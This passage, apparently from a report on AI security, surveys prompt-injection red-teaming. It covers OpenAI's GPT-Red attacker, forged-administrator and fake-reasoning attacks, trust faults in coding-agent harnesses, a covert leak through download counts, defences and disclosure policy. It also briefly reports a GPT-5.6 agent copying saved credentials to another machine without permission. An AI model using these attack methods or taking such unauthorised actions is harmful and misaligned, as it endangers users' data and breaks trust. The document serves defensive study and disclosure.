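These results compare one model before and after a specific course of training, so they are good evidence that the training helped. The training slightly lowered the quality of the model's chat answers but hardly changed its science and mathematics scores. Most of the tests involved direct injections, though the trained model also got the top score on an internal test with fixed attacks on agents.

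### What self-play adds

Wallace and colleagues first tested whether it helps an attacker to try drafts on the defender. A frozen attacker either wrote several independent attacks or used the defender's responses to revise one attack the same number of times. Revision succeeded in more cases for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew with more queries.

The researchers then trained a small GPT-5-series defender against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test draft attacks, and a model that trained alongside the defender (self-play). The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct injections. This is the clearest evidence that self-play helps, since the experiment varied only the attacker. It doesn't show how large the benefit would be for indirect injections or for a full-sized model.

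During self-play, the attack success rate (ASR) repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker used crude commands to ignore previous instructions. It later developed fake reasoning, in which the text imitates the defender's private chain of thought, so the defender treats the attacker's plan as a conclusion it has already reached.

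An attacker that keeps adapting could forget its older methods. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better, including against early defenders. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others, and were more likely to settle on one strategy.

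### Why OpenAI used many defenders

Self-play with a single defender also tended to produce repetitive attacks, because one strategy that beats the current defender is enough.

When defenders vary, an attacker can get more reward by testing each one and choosing its strategy to match. Suppose one defender resists forged administrator messages but falls for fake reasoning, and another has the opposite weakness. An attacker that uses only one of these strategies will fail against one of the defenders.

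Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which they interpret as evidence that GPT-Red had tailored them to each defender. Some of these failures could be chance, because an attack that worked once may not work again even on the same model. Wallace and colleagues also say GPT-Red's attacks are varied, but they base this on reading the attacks and don't report a diversity score.

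The final version trained on a range of defenders, including OpenAI's own models up to GPT-5.5.

### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

For its best-known test, OpenAI recreated scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 public competition. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attack in each scenario with one written by a model, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could not query the target, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did best, and according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), it succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people.

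The 13 per cent is more likely an average over individual human attacks than the contestants' combined success rate. In the competition, contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest ASR, in 35 per cent of scenarios, so it would be odd if all of them together had managed only 13 per cent against GPT-5.1. The paper also describes the comparison as one of average ASR. If so, GPT-Red beat a typical human attack by a wide margin, but the test doesn't show how it compares with the best attack that hundreds of people could find.

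The scenarios and goals were also fixed in advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may be better at thinking of new scenarios or new classes of attack.

### Ten data-theft tasks

The second test targeted a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker had to make the agent leak data in ten scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. The attacker could choose the order of the scenarios and apply what it learned from one to the next. GPT-Red and an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 each made three independent runs with the same setup.

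GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones while GPT-5.5 made little further progress. GPT-Red also used fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) when it succeeded. Since GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, the difference probably comes from its attack training. But ten tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the target was a small model.

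### The office vending machine

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a product already in use. Vendy, built by the company Andon Labs, is an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red had three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price allowed
- order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50
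- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red received a description and a simulation of the Vendy agent. It could send messages to the simulated agent and watch its tool calls. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals. Its message included forged metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

The result shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system. It is little evidence of how often this would happen, because it involved one product and an unusually good simulation. An outsider would have to build their own simulation or practise on the live system, where someone might notice the attempts. OpenAI says it disclosed the vulnerabilities and that new safeguards were being tested.

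### GPT-5.6 after training on the attacks

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red through self-play, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play. The GPT-5.6 family consists of the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, then used the weaker half to train GPT-5.6 and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and held out agentic coding entirely. Across these held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 per cent and 89 per cent of the attacks. Labelling and scoring errors make a perfect score impossible on some of the sets.

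This is a harder test than a random split, since the test attacks are stronger than any in training. But all the attacks came from the same attacker, and splitting them by strength can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The coding results are more informative for tools like the one in the GitHub example, because GPT-5.6 had not trained on any of GPT-Red's coding attacks.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked OpenAI's recent models on the competition scenarios and could query them freely. Its ASR fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact figures from an update to OpenAI's system card: 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. These are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared with the 84 per cent of scenarios in which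 GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1.

At Sol's rate, about one attempt in 27 succeeds. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that these successes add up over hundreds or thousands of attempts. But OpenAI ran the test without the system-level protections of a finished product, and real attackers cannot query the model as freely as GPT-Red did.

GPT-5.6 did even better when Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition. It resisted all of them, although one was mistakenly scored as a success. However, people had written those attacks against older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's alignment tests, warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

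The largest improvements were on direct injections. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of a set of fake-reasoning attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. According to OpenAI, Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the fake-reasoning method, and an attacker model that specialised in it generated the attacks. The improvement on these attacks therefore shows that OpenAI can train a model to resist a known class of attack very well, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to classes that GPT-Red has not found.

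These tests don't measure whether an agent stays within its own user's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding work, Sol goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case it found saved login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. An agent like this could ignore the stranger's comment on GitHub and still close the old request without being asked.

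### How much of the improvement came from GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, with earlier releases such as GPT-5.1. Those releases also differ from it in capabilities and other training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the attacks. Isolating it would require comparing GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

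The system card gives some idea of when the improvements happened. It reports the share of known indirect attacks that each model resisted:

| Model | Attacks through connected services | Stronger attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

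Most of the improvement in the first column came with GPT-5.2, long before the final version of GPT-Red. OpenAI had been training on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. If the announcement is right, the biggest jump came without any attacks from GPT-Red. The second column fits the claims for GPT-Red better, since resistance rose by 21 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

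GPT-Red likely contributed to GPT-5.6's robustness, because in small-scale experiments GPT-5 Mini became more robust after training against a frozen attacker, and a small defender improved further in self-play. How much GPT-Red contributed is unknown.

Using GPT-Red to test GPT-5.6 is also a problem because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 by testing drafts of its attacks, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. RL-Hammer's attackers sometimes failed completely against a model they had not trained on. A tougher test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure its attack success rate.

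### A less favourable comparison

Figures from outside OpenAI show much less progress. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results, apparently Anthropic's own, from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.8 per cent of cases against GPT-5.5, 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5.

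Sol's 20 per cent is compatible with OpenAI's 3.77 per cent, because the first figure allows 15 attempts and the second counts single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 per cent chance of succeeding, about 44 per cent of cases would have at least one successful attack within 15 attempts. The two tests do conflict on the trend, since OpenAI found a clear improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and this benchmark showed almost none. They also disagree about the smaller models, which were slightly more robust than Sol in OpenAI's test but less robust in this benchmark.

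One explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular, and much of this resistance did not carry over to attacks from other sources. Differences in scenarios, settings or the amount of reasoning could also be responsible. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its figures need independent confirmation as much as OpenAI's do.

Outsiders can check some of the work. OpenAI has released the IH-Challenge tasks and their checking programs, so other researchers can repeat that training on their own models. They can also attack GPT-5.6 with their own systems. They can't rerun the main experiments, because OpenAI withholds GPT-Red to keep its abilities away from attackers.

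### Training the next attacker

OpenAI plans to repeat the process, using each new model to help train a stronger GPT-Red and each new GPT-Red to train a more robust model. It has since released newer models, but their published scores do not always show whether robustness improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the versions of Sol and Luna added to ChatGPT in August, reports that Sol resisted every known attack through connected services. GPT-5.5 Instant had already done the same, which left no room for improvement on this test.

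Wallace and colleagues expect more robust defenders to provide a better learning signal for the next attacker, but this holds only while the attacker sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 3.77 per cent, about 26 per cent of groups of eight attempts would include a success, which is enough to learn from. At 0.05 per cent, the rate for direct injections, only about 0.4 per cent would. To train a better attacker for direct injections, OpenAI will probably have to keep some weaker defenders in training or find a way to reward near misses.

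## What retraining a tool repairs and what needs a software fix

When GPT-Red finds a working attack, OpenAI can train its next model to resist it. But retraining changes only the model's weights, and several of the flaws that outsiders reported in 2026 had little to do with the model. Cursor ran a planted git.exe without involving any model, so training would not have stopped it.

The vendor of the coding agent in the GitHub example could instead patch the harness, and either the vendor or the developer could narrow the agent's permissions.

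| | New model weights | Harness patch | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the GitHub example | Train the agent to ignore strangers' instructions | Strip hidden comments before the model reads the issue | Give the agent read-only access |
| Flaws it reaches | The model obeys text it should ignore | The software lacks a check or gets one wrong | Any flaw, but it only limits the damage |
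| Time to ship | A training run and new tests, then at once for a hosted model | Days to months, then whenever users update | At once, but often one project at a time |
| How to check it | Run many new attacks and ordinary tasks | Replay the attack and test the code around it | Try the forbidden action with the agent's credentials |

Permissions are the easiest to check. If the agent's access token is read-only, GitHub will reject a request to close an issue no matter what the model has read, and one test confirms this. Testing a retrained model takes many runs and produces only an estimate.

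One flaw in Claude Code's GitHub workflow shows how the three repairs overlap. The workflow was supposed to process text only from trusted people, but GMO Flatt Security found a way around that check. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, an attacker could register a bot account, then use prompt injection to steal login tokens. A more resistant model might have ignored the injection. Anthropic fixed the check within four days. The workflow's default permissions made the flaw much worse because they let the agent change code as well as read it. Anthropic also used the workflow on the workflow's own code, so an attacker could have altered that code and reached every project that relied on it.

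A patch can also be the only complete repair. In Plugin4Shell, the agents didn't check that the plugin they received was the reviewed version. Help Net Security reports that the flaw's discoverers think no marketplace can guarantee protection by itself, because the check has to run inside the agent.

### The response loop for Atlas

OpenAI built what it calls a rapid response loop to repair the agent in its Atlas browser. As OpenAI described it in December 2025, the loop works like this:

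- The automated red-teamer finds a new class of injection that works on the current agent.
- OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that the agent currently fails to resist. The agent should learn to ignore the injection and carry on with the user's task.
- OpenAI examines the traces of successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model. These can lead to changes in monitoring, in the safety instructions the model receives, or in other safeguards around it.
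- OpenAI ships the new model and safeguards, and the search continues.

OpenAI can also start the loop with an attack it has observed in the wild, by having its red-teamer imitate the attacker's technique. The red-teamer has an advantage over the attacker because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users.

The post demonstrates one attack, the email that made the agent send a resignation letter. This is good evidence that the red-teamer can find a realistic attack on a multi-step task. But the post only asserts that the retrained agent resists attacks better and that the loop can substantially reduce real-world risk. It gives no attack success rate before or after the training. It also doesn't report the time between finding an attack and shipping the repair, so readers can't tell how fast the loop is.

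Success rates alone would not have shown how much the retraining helped, because the same update also strengthened the safeguards around the model. To measure the retraining's effect separately, OpenAI would have had to test the old and new models with identical safeguards.

OpenAI also advises users to check confirmation requests carefully, since the agent is designed to ask before certain actions, such as sending an email. The confirmation step works as a permission check, so it could stop an attack that has already fooled the model. OpenAI does not say whether the agent in the resignation example asked first.

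### PIPETTE

He et al. report the before-and-after figures that the Atlas post lacks. Their system, PIPETTE, first trains an attacker against a fixed copy of the target, with extra reward for new strategies. It then trains the defender on the successful attacks. Unlike in OpenAI's self-play, the attacker and defender never train at the same time.

The defender's basic reward follows the same all-or-nothing rule as in the self-play example. An agent that ignores the hidden comment but never finishes the summary gets 0, and so does an agent that closes the old request, although the two need different corrections. He and colleagues therefore add two more signals.

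One training method rewards the model for doing two things in its reasoning before it acts: looking for instructions in the latest tool result, and confirming that each planned action serves a goal the user authorised. A judge model scores whether it did both.

The other signal scores each token the defender writes. During training, the software knows exactly which text is the injection. It calculates how probable the token would have been if a note had told the model to ignore that text, and how probable if a note had told the model to obey it:

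token score = log (probability if told to ignore / probability if told to obey)

Suppose the first token of a request to close the old issue has a probability of 0.1 with the first note and 0.6 with the second. Its score is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes the token less likely. A token in the summary might have these probabilities reversed and a score of about +1.8. The defender writes its answer without either note, since no one will supply a note after release.

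He and colleagues trained PIPETTE on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from the AgentDyn benchmark. They then tested it on AgentDojo, which shares none of those tasks, using two search programs that revise an attack based on the agent's response. The table shows results for the more successful program, which could make up to 248 attempts in each of 40 cases, and the agents' performance on 97 tasks without an attack.

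| Model | Cases broken before training | After | Ordinary tasks completed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

The training did no measurable harm to ordinary performance, where each change was a single task. Under attack, however, the share of users' tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed fell from 97.5 per cent to 87.5 or 90 per cent, depending on the search program. With SecOPD, a rival form of training, the model completed slightly more of these tasks, but the stronger search program broke 30 per cent of cases.

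Better attacks and better training both contributed. When the smaller Qwen3-4B was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, the strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded in eight of 40 cases, compared with 19 after training on PISmith's. Training the same model to copy recorded good behaviour reduced this to one case. But on Llama, copying lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 40.2 to 29.9 per cent, while PIPETTE's full method preserved it. He et al. caution that the two sets of attacks also differed in size and sampling, so variety may not explain the whole difference in results.

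They also compared PIPETTE with protections that don't change the model's weights. In one of these, CaMeL, one model plans the agent's actions from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded on average 33.3 per cent of the time without protection, 1.7 per cent with CaMeL and 0.5 per cent with PIPETTE. While under attack, the agent completed 37 per cent of users' tasks with CaMeL and 58 per cent with PIPETTE.

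Retraining did better on both measures in this test, but with CaMeL, if the plan is fixed in advance, an injection cannot add a tool call to it, however persuasive the wording. PIPETTE's 0.5 per cent is an average over the attacks that He and colleagues tried, so it does not give the same kind of assurance.

### Why fixed tests mislead

That average comes from attacks that existed before the defence, but a real attacker can study the defence and then write an attack to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested how much this matters for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, other automated searches and human attackers, and succeeded more than 90 per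 cent of the time against most of them.

A fixed test can measure whether a defence stops known attacks, which is useful for catching a model that has got worse, but it cannot show how the defence would fare against someone trying to break it. The test may also become less informative each time a developer adjusts the defence to pass it.

PIPETTE's tests on the 40 AgentDojo cases partly address this problem, because the search programs adapted to what the hardened agents did. But the programs used small, 4-billion-parameter models to write and judge attacks, and He and colleagues gave the programs no instructions specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the defender's two checks might write text to pass them, for example by making the hostile action look like part of what the user authorised.

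Results for another defence, Meta-SecAlign, show why the attacker's strength matters. The more successful of He and colleagues' search programs broke it in 12.5 per cent of cases. PISmith, which trained an attacker model specifically against Meta-SecAlign, had succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts on reading tasks. The tasks differed, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but a vendor that ran only the search could easily have concluded that Meta-SecAlign was safer than it is.

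### What a 1 per cent success rate allows

Even a low success rate measured with a strong attacker does not mean what a patch means. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1 per cent per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
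|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Retraining that reduces an attack's success rate from 10 to 1 per cent means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps if each attempt takes a lot of effort or is likely to attract attention. But filing a GitHub issue is easy and unlikely to be noticed, and an attacker can file the same text in hundreds of projects. If the harness instead strips HTML comments, an instruction hidden in one never reaches the model, so it fails however many times the attacker tries.

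The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue. Suppose the average is 1 per cent because the agent always obeys the comment in one project out of 100 and never in the others. An attacker who tries 100 times against one randomly chosen project has only a 1 per cent chance of success, while one who tries every project once is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than calculated. The vendor can also reduce the number of attempts by detecting and blocking the attacker, so the monitoring side of OpenAI's loop matters even if the model still makes mistakes.

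### Recent results for leading models

Published attack success rates are measured over different numbers of attempts, and with the vendor's extra safeguards either on or off. OpenAI's 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol is the rate per attempt with product safeguards off. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would produce at least one success about 98 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also covers the agent without the additional safeguards used in production. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. On the benchmark that Schneier quoted, attackers had broken Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases within 15 attempts. But resisting prompt injection is a separate skill from refusing a user's own harmful requests, and in Anthropic's agent tests Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than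 any other model evaluated.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger protections in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those protections have a different purpose from defences against prompt injection, but they show that safeguards can change a product's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

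The figures for Google's latest models come from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the probability that each model was compromised across 15 indirect attacks. Gemini 4 Argon (2.3 per cent) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5 per cent) had the best results in the test, with Claude models close behind. UA.News does not mention whether any product safeguards were on.

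Models that anyone can download generally did worse. The rate was 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed some of its other safety tests with Nvidia, but says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. Nvidia's model came last in this assessment, so the results show no obvious favouritism.

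If Gray Swan's figure is the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works, Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 per cent corresponds to about 0.16 per cent per attack. An attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would then have about a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Google's new models resist these attacks far better than the weakest models, but a developer still shouldn't give them access to secrets on the assumption that an injection will never work.

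### Novee's attacks on three harnesses

In August 2026, Novee Security presented Elad Meged's attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single hostile GitHub issue could start an attack on an agent with default settings. All three vendors had built defences into the agents. Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the actual vulnerabilities lay in how the harnesses assigned trust.

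The common fault was that one part of the harness made a safety decision and a later part relied on it in a different situation. For example, one part might let an agent run any command that only reads information, while another posts the agent's output on a public page. Each behavior looks reasonable alone, but together they let the agent read a password and publish it.

| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex |
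|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the harness | It approved actions as safe without checking where their results would go | It did not enforce a restriction set by the operator when a command ran | One stage could write a file that the next stage trusted |
| Effect | Theft of credentials and execution of the attacker's code | Theft of credentials that could let an attacker change Google's code | Lasting control over later stages |
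| Vendor's response | Several patches and a CVE | A new trust model for automated runs | Separate stages in OpenAI's own repository and a warning in the documentation |

Retraining could still have made these attacks less likely, because a model that ignored the hostile issue would have stopped them at the start. But the software faults would have remained for the next successful injection to exploit.

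In the Codex case, retraining might even have taught the model to follow malicious instructions. The first stage could write to AGENTS.md, a standing-instructions file that OpenAI's training tasks for GPT-Red treat as privileged. A model trained to treat the file that way will probably follow what it says, so the harness has to keep untrusted text out of it.

### How one patch led to the next attack

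As Meged used each of Anthropic's patches to find his next attack on Claude Code, his attacks became harder to detect.

One of the later flaws involved Claude Code's ability to fetch files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to the advisory reproduced by GitLab, the site counted these requests as downloads. A hijacked agent could therefore encode a secret in which files it requested, and the attacker could recover it from the download counts. The agent never had to contact the attacker's server or change anything in the project, so a read-only project token would not have prevented the leak.

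Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2.1.163. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-54316* rates its severity at 6.0, partly because an attacker first had to expose the agent to hostile text. Users with automatic updates received the fix, but everyone else had to install it themselves.

Meged wants harnesses to check trust again when something is used. In the GitHub example, the harness would check the agent's output just before posting it, even if it had already approved the command that produced it. This would catch new combinations of old features if the final check can recognise a secret or an action the user did not request. Guan got past both a filter and a secret scanner in GitHub's Copilot agent.

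Google made the most structural change of the three vendors. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the record of Google's advisory from April, describes stricter rules for the tools that Gemini CLI may use and a new way of deciding which folders to trust when no person is present. Google warned that the change could break existing automated workflows. Patching one command at a time avoids this risk, which may be one reason vendors prefer smaller patches.

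OpenAI's response protects its own repository better than its customers, because separating the stages of its workflow leaves other workflows unchanged. Underhill reports that the researchers warned similar workflows may still be vulnerable. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that more than 100 public repositories have configurations like those Novee attacked. Their owners may have to change the workflows themselves and limit the agents' token permissions, even if they have installed every update.

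### Paying for each bypass

Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay him in every round, but he argues that a bounty for each bypass is misleading, because the vendor's records show a series of successful repairs while the underlying weakness remains.

Paying only once for the underlying fault, as Anthropic's written policy allows, could discourage researchers from testing patches. If Anthropic had done this after Meged's first report, he would have had less reason to look for the next bypass, and the company might not have learned that its patch was incomplete.

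A vendor can avoid both problems by separating payment from repair. It can pay for each new bypass, close that report once the patch works, and keep a single case open for the design fault behind the bypasses. It should close that case only after changing the design and paying researchers, including the one who broke the old version, to attack the new one.

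## How much to publish and whom else to tell

Whether or not the vendor fixes the coding agent, the developer in the GitHub example may want to write about the hidden comment. The write-up could just warn users in one line to keep the agent away from strangers' issues, or it could include the comment for anyone to copy. The vendor faces the same choice with attacks that its own red-teamer finds. It also has to decide whether to warn other vendors whose agents may be vulnerable to the same attack.

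### What each release gives an attacker

| Release | What an attacker gains | Who gains on the defending side |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that names the product and a precaution | A product worth examining | The product's users, who can protect themselves at once |
| A description of the method | An idea that still needs working text | Makers of similar tools, who can check their own |
| A working exploit | One attack to copy until the tool changes | Customers and testers, who can check whether a fix works |
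| A collection of attacks | Many attacks to try, and examples for training an attacker model | Vendors without a red team, and independent testers |
| A trained attacker model | New attacks on new targets | Vendors that can afford to run it and retrain |

This order is only a rough guide. A collection of attacks that every current model resists is worth less to an attacker than one fresh exploit. An attacker can also sometimes easily use the material in one row to produce the material in the next. Chen and colleagues released the code for AutoInject, which trains a small, freely available model. Anyone who can query a target can use that code to train an attack model, so releasing the code is not much different from releasing the trained model.

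Withholding code gives little protection if the description is good. Nasr and colleagues did not release the code for one of their automated searches in *The Attacker Moves Second*. To compare it with AutoInject, Chen and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, and a competent attacker could do the same. Withholding code also hinders researchers, who can't be sure that a rebuilt attack is as strong as the original.

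### Why OpenAI kept GPT-Red and others published

Few others could afford the computing power that went into GPT-Red, so releasing it would give attackers a tool they could not easily build. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-Red is highly controllable when given a few examples or general guidance on strategy, so a stolen copy would be easy to aim at a new target.

PISmith and AutoInject are much smaller. Two other research groups have already trained PISmith attackers for their own experiments, so keeping the original model secret would protect very little. Publishing such methods lets defenders test their systems against attacks that outsiders can build anyway.

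OpenAI published some of GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues print eight, which they describe as randomly chosen, and compare GPT-5.6's responses with those of older models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI waited until its newest model had learned to resist such attacks, much as a software vendor waits for a patch. But anyone still using an older model remains exposed. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models GPT-Red had not trained against, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

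The organisers of the Gray Swan competition shared far more data with companies than with the public, which received only attacks that had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. This protects the sponsors' customers better than it protects people who run Qwen.

### What conferences ask of authors

Academic authors also have to satisfy the conference that publishes their paper. As of 2025, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) considered 45 to 90 days' notice to the vendor before publication consistent with authors' ethical duties. Authors could notify the vendor after submitting the paper, but the paper had to explain what they had done or planned to do. USENIX Security, another leading security conference, also asked authors to explain how they would handle vulnerabilities, and expected them to share their code and data unless they could justify withholding them.

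The machine-learning conferences had more general rules. NeurIPS had a code of ethics and a checklist with a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. ICML required an impact statement, but authors who saw nothing in particular to highlight could use a standard sentence.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) presented a new attack on OpenAI's models and linked to the code. Its impact statement is ICML's standard sentence, which doesn't mention telling any vendor, although OpenAI had received the attack months earlier through its own contest. The security conferences' rules would have required the paper to describe that disclosure, so readers would have known that OpenAI had had time to respond.

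### One attack, two discoverers

In this attack, which Ye and colleagues call CoT Forgery, the attacker writes fake reasoning that imitates the model's own thoughts. GPT-Red also discovered it.

Ye and colleagues tested the forged-reasoning attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4 per cent of the requests when these were plain or used standard jailbreaks. Forged reasoning raised the success rate to above 80 per cent on three models and to between 17 and 52 per cent on the other three, all GPT-5 models. They also tested agents asked to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload a file of secrets. An ordinary injection worked at most 2 per cent of the time on all but one model. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model.

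A forgery's success depends mostly on its style, and its argument doesn't have to make sense. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked nearly as often as plausible ones (60 per cent against 63). When another model rewrote the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument, the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

Ye and Cui built the attack for a contest on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), entries were due on 26 August 2025, and a workshop was scheduled for 7 October. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner recalls that their project was his favourite at the workshop, which an OpenAI researcher hosted. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the attack won the contest.

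When OpenAI announced GPT-Red nine months after the workshop, it credited an early version with finding this "novel class" of attacks and did not mention Ye and Cui. In a footnote to their paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the attack as independently novel when they found it and cite Ye and colleagues as concurrent work. The footnote doesn't date the discovery, so outsiders can't tell who was first. The GPT-Red team may well not have known about the contest entry, since teams in a large company often miss one another's work, and no public evidence shows that the team used it.

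If two groups found the attack separately, a third could have too. OpenAI therefore could not count on secrecy to protect other companies' users while it trained its own models to resist it.

### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities the company finds in other people's software. A security engineer reviews each report, and OpenAI then sends it privately to the vendor or maintainer. The policy sets no fixed deadline for publication, but OpenAI may publish without permission if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. It may also inform coordinators and government agencies such as CISA.

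The policy covers flaws that OpenAI finds by reviewing code or while using other companies' products. It does not mention attacks OpenAI finds against its own models that might also work on a competitor's. A generous reading could include them, because the policy names the security of the whole ecosystem as a primary goal and allows for other ways of finding flaws. But OpenAI reserves the right to depart from the policy, so even then it would not have to notify anyone.

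Anthropic's position is similar. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source software and to closed software that Anthropic has permission to test. A competitor's hosted model would normally fall outside both categories.

Within those limits, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). A large developer can clearly report flaws to other projects on this scale. The low share of patches suggests that recipients have trouble keeping up, although some reports may be recent and Anthropic may not know about every fix.

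The most relevant arrangement is a March 2025 agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks and adversarial inputs as examples, so the fake-reasoning attack appears to qualify. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories".

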